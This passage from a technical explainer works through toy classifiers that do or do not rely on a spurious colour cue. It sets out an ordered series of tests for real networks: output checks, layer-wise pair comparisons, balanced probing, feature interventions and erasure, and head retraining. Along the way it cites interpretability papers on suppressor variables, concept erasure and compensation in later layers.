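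C is also artificial in that ordinary training with weight decay would tend to produce the head (1, 0, 0) instead, which does equally well with smaller weights. Cancellation becomes useful when one feature mixes the label with the nuisance cue. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) analyses a two-feature classifier of this type. In the simplest version, one feature is the label plus a disturbance and the other is the disturbance alone, so weights of 1 and −1 recover the label perfectly. The second feature counts as important in tests that delete or shuffle it, even though it is unrelated to the label.

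When both features are noisy, the best weights cancel only part of the colour. Suppose the features are y + c + n₁ and c + n₂, and the training data are balanced. Within a class, each feature has a variance of 1.25 and their covariance is 1, which gives weights of 1 and −0.8. A fifth of the colour remains in the score, and accuracy is 97.0% when colour agrees with the class and 89.4% when it doesn't. Weights of 1 and −1 would give 92.1% in both cases but a lower average, because subtracting all of the colour also adds more of n₂. Balanced data therefore don't guarantee an invariant head if the extractor has mixed colour with shape.

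### An order of tests for a real network

The table suggests running the cheap tests that need no assumptions about directions first:

1. Check the output. Recolour the test images in several ways and record the change in the class scores as well as the accuracy for each combination of label and colour. The adversarially trained network that Kihara and colleagues tested already failed here. If the answers depend on colour, it's still worth asking where the dependence shrinks.

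2. Measure the change layer by layer on the same pairs of images. If a complete layer does not change at all, colour has gone by that point. For comparison, make changes that should matter too. *CI-JEPA* (2026) pairs flower photographs with tinted or blurred copies and with copies lacking the flower's centre, then divides the effect of the second kind of change by that of the first. The ratio describes the features, not the head: it would be 1 for both B and D, since flipping the label and flipping the colour each move one feature by 2.

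3. Probe for colour, with balanced images, a nonlinear probe and a greyscale baseline. The balance matters a great deal. On the biased data, a probe that guesses colour from A's label feature is right 93.0% of the time, although A's features contain no colour.

4. Intervene on the features just before the head. First swap all of them between the two versions of an image, then swap or delete smaller parts, and report each partial effect beside the whole one. Choose the parts in advance, or on other images, and compare them with random parts of the same size.

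5. Replace the head, once with balanced data and once with biased data. Train a new head on a standard classifier's features in the same way, as a reference.

The intervention in step 4 also needs balanced images. In B, the colour direction estimated from the biased data is (0.9, 1), scaled to length 1. Projecting it out changes the head's effective weights to the proportions 1 to −0.9, so accuracy becomes 55.9% when colour agrees and 99.8% when it does not. The edit itself would make B appear to depend strongly on colour. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) reports a related problem with text, where the trade-off between erasing an attribute and keeping useful information was worse when the attribute was distributed more unevenly across the classes.

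An edit should also be complete, meaning that it fully changes the target property, and selective, meaning that it leaves other properties alone. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) compared leading methods on language models and found a tradeoff between completeness and selectivity in all of them. Edits that switched a property to another value were more complete and more reliable than edits that removed it, which is a reason to swap colours rather than erase them where recoloured copies are available.

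Even a correct erasure can remove more than colour. In D, erasing the second feature removes n₂ as well as c. If we know each image's colour, we can use a variant of *LEACE* that subtracts only the part of the features that colour predicts. D would then classify 96.3% of images correctly in both groups instead of 97.7%, because half of n₂ remains in the score.

Random controls and the probe's own response help to interpret an edit that has no effect on the answers. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that, in a language model, deleting features that only the probe relied on disturbed the probe but not the model's behaviour. Deleting features that both relied on changed the model's answers much more than deleting random ones did. Deleting B's second feature matches the probe-only pattern, since the probe falls to 50% while the classifier's accuracy stays at 97.7%.

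The result of step 5 depends on how strong the bias is. With the features of B, C or D, a fresh discriminant head has a worst-group accuracy of 89.9% when colour agrees with the label in 90% of the training images, 80.8% at 95%, 59.3% at 99% and 50% at 100%. At 95%, replacing the original head with the fresh one hardly changes D's worst-group accuracy, which goes from 81.4% to 80.8%, while B and C lose 17 points. On CelebA, Deng and colleagues' standard classifier behaved like D and their Group DRO classifier more like B or C, though their tests can't distinguish B from C.

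A new head's result applies only to the task it was trained for. Deng and colleagues also trained biased heads on the same frozen extractors to detect smiling. Their penalty on gender differences raised the Group DRO extractor's worst-group accuracy from 74.0% to 79.6%, but lowered the JTT extractor's from 71.3% to 68.0%.

### What the example leaves out

Real extractors can weaken a cue without removing it. If B's second feature were 0.5c + n₂, the probe would score 84.1% and the biased fresh head 93.5% in the worst group, both between the values for A and B. The original classifier would still be 97.7% accurate for either colour. Most real networks probably fall in this range, so it is better to report the size of each effect than to assign a network to one of the four columns.

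The features here also encode colour in the simplest possible way. A fifth classifier, with features y + n₁ and yc + n₂ and the head (1, 0), encodes colour only as a product with the type of bird, like the second layer of the earlier four-bird example. It matches A in almost every row of the table. Even the biased fresh head scores 97.7%, because yc has the same average for waterbirds and landbirds. Yet multiplying the two features and taking the sign recovers the colour 95.6% of the time. Only the paired-image test in the table detects the colour, because recolouring the bird changes the second feature by 2.

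*A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) gives an example of information hidden from linear probes in a trained network. After the first block, a linear probe explained 90% of the variation in a measure of a galaxy's spatial extent. Linear erasure reduced this to nearly zero, while a control eraser fitted to shuffled labels had no effect. One attention step later, a new linear probe could recover the property almost as well as if nothing had been erased, so a test at a single layer would have suggested that the information was gone.

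Finally, the four classifiers have no layers between the edit and the head. Suppose a later layer computed C's third feature from its second. Deleting the second feature before that layer would remove both, and accuracy would stay at 97.7% for both groups. Deleting the third feature after that layer would still give 99.8% for one group and 50% for the other, so only the later edit would reveal the cancellation.

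Something similar may explain reports that later layers make up for deleted components, such as *The Hydra Effect* (2023). Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the later components were already opposing the signal, and that deleting it merely ends this opposition. They varied the strength of a true-or-false signal in four language models rather than only deleting it. Of 81 later directions that the signal could reach, 68 responded in proportion to its strength, and 52 of those opposed it. Straight lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the responses at intermediate strengths fairly well. Recolouring an image by varying amounts would allow the same check in a classifier and help distinguish a layer that always opposes colour from one that reacts only when an edit has removed it.
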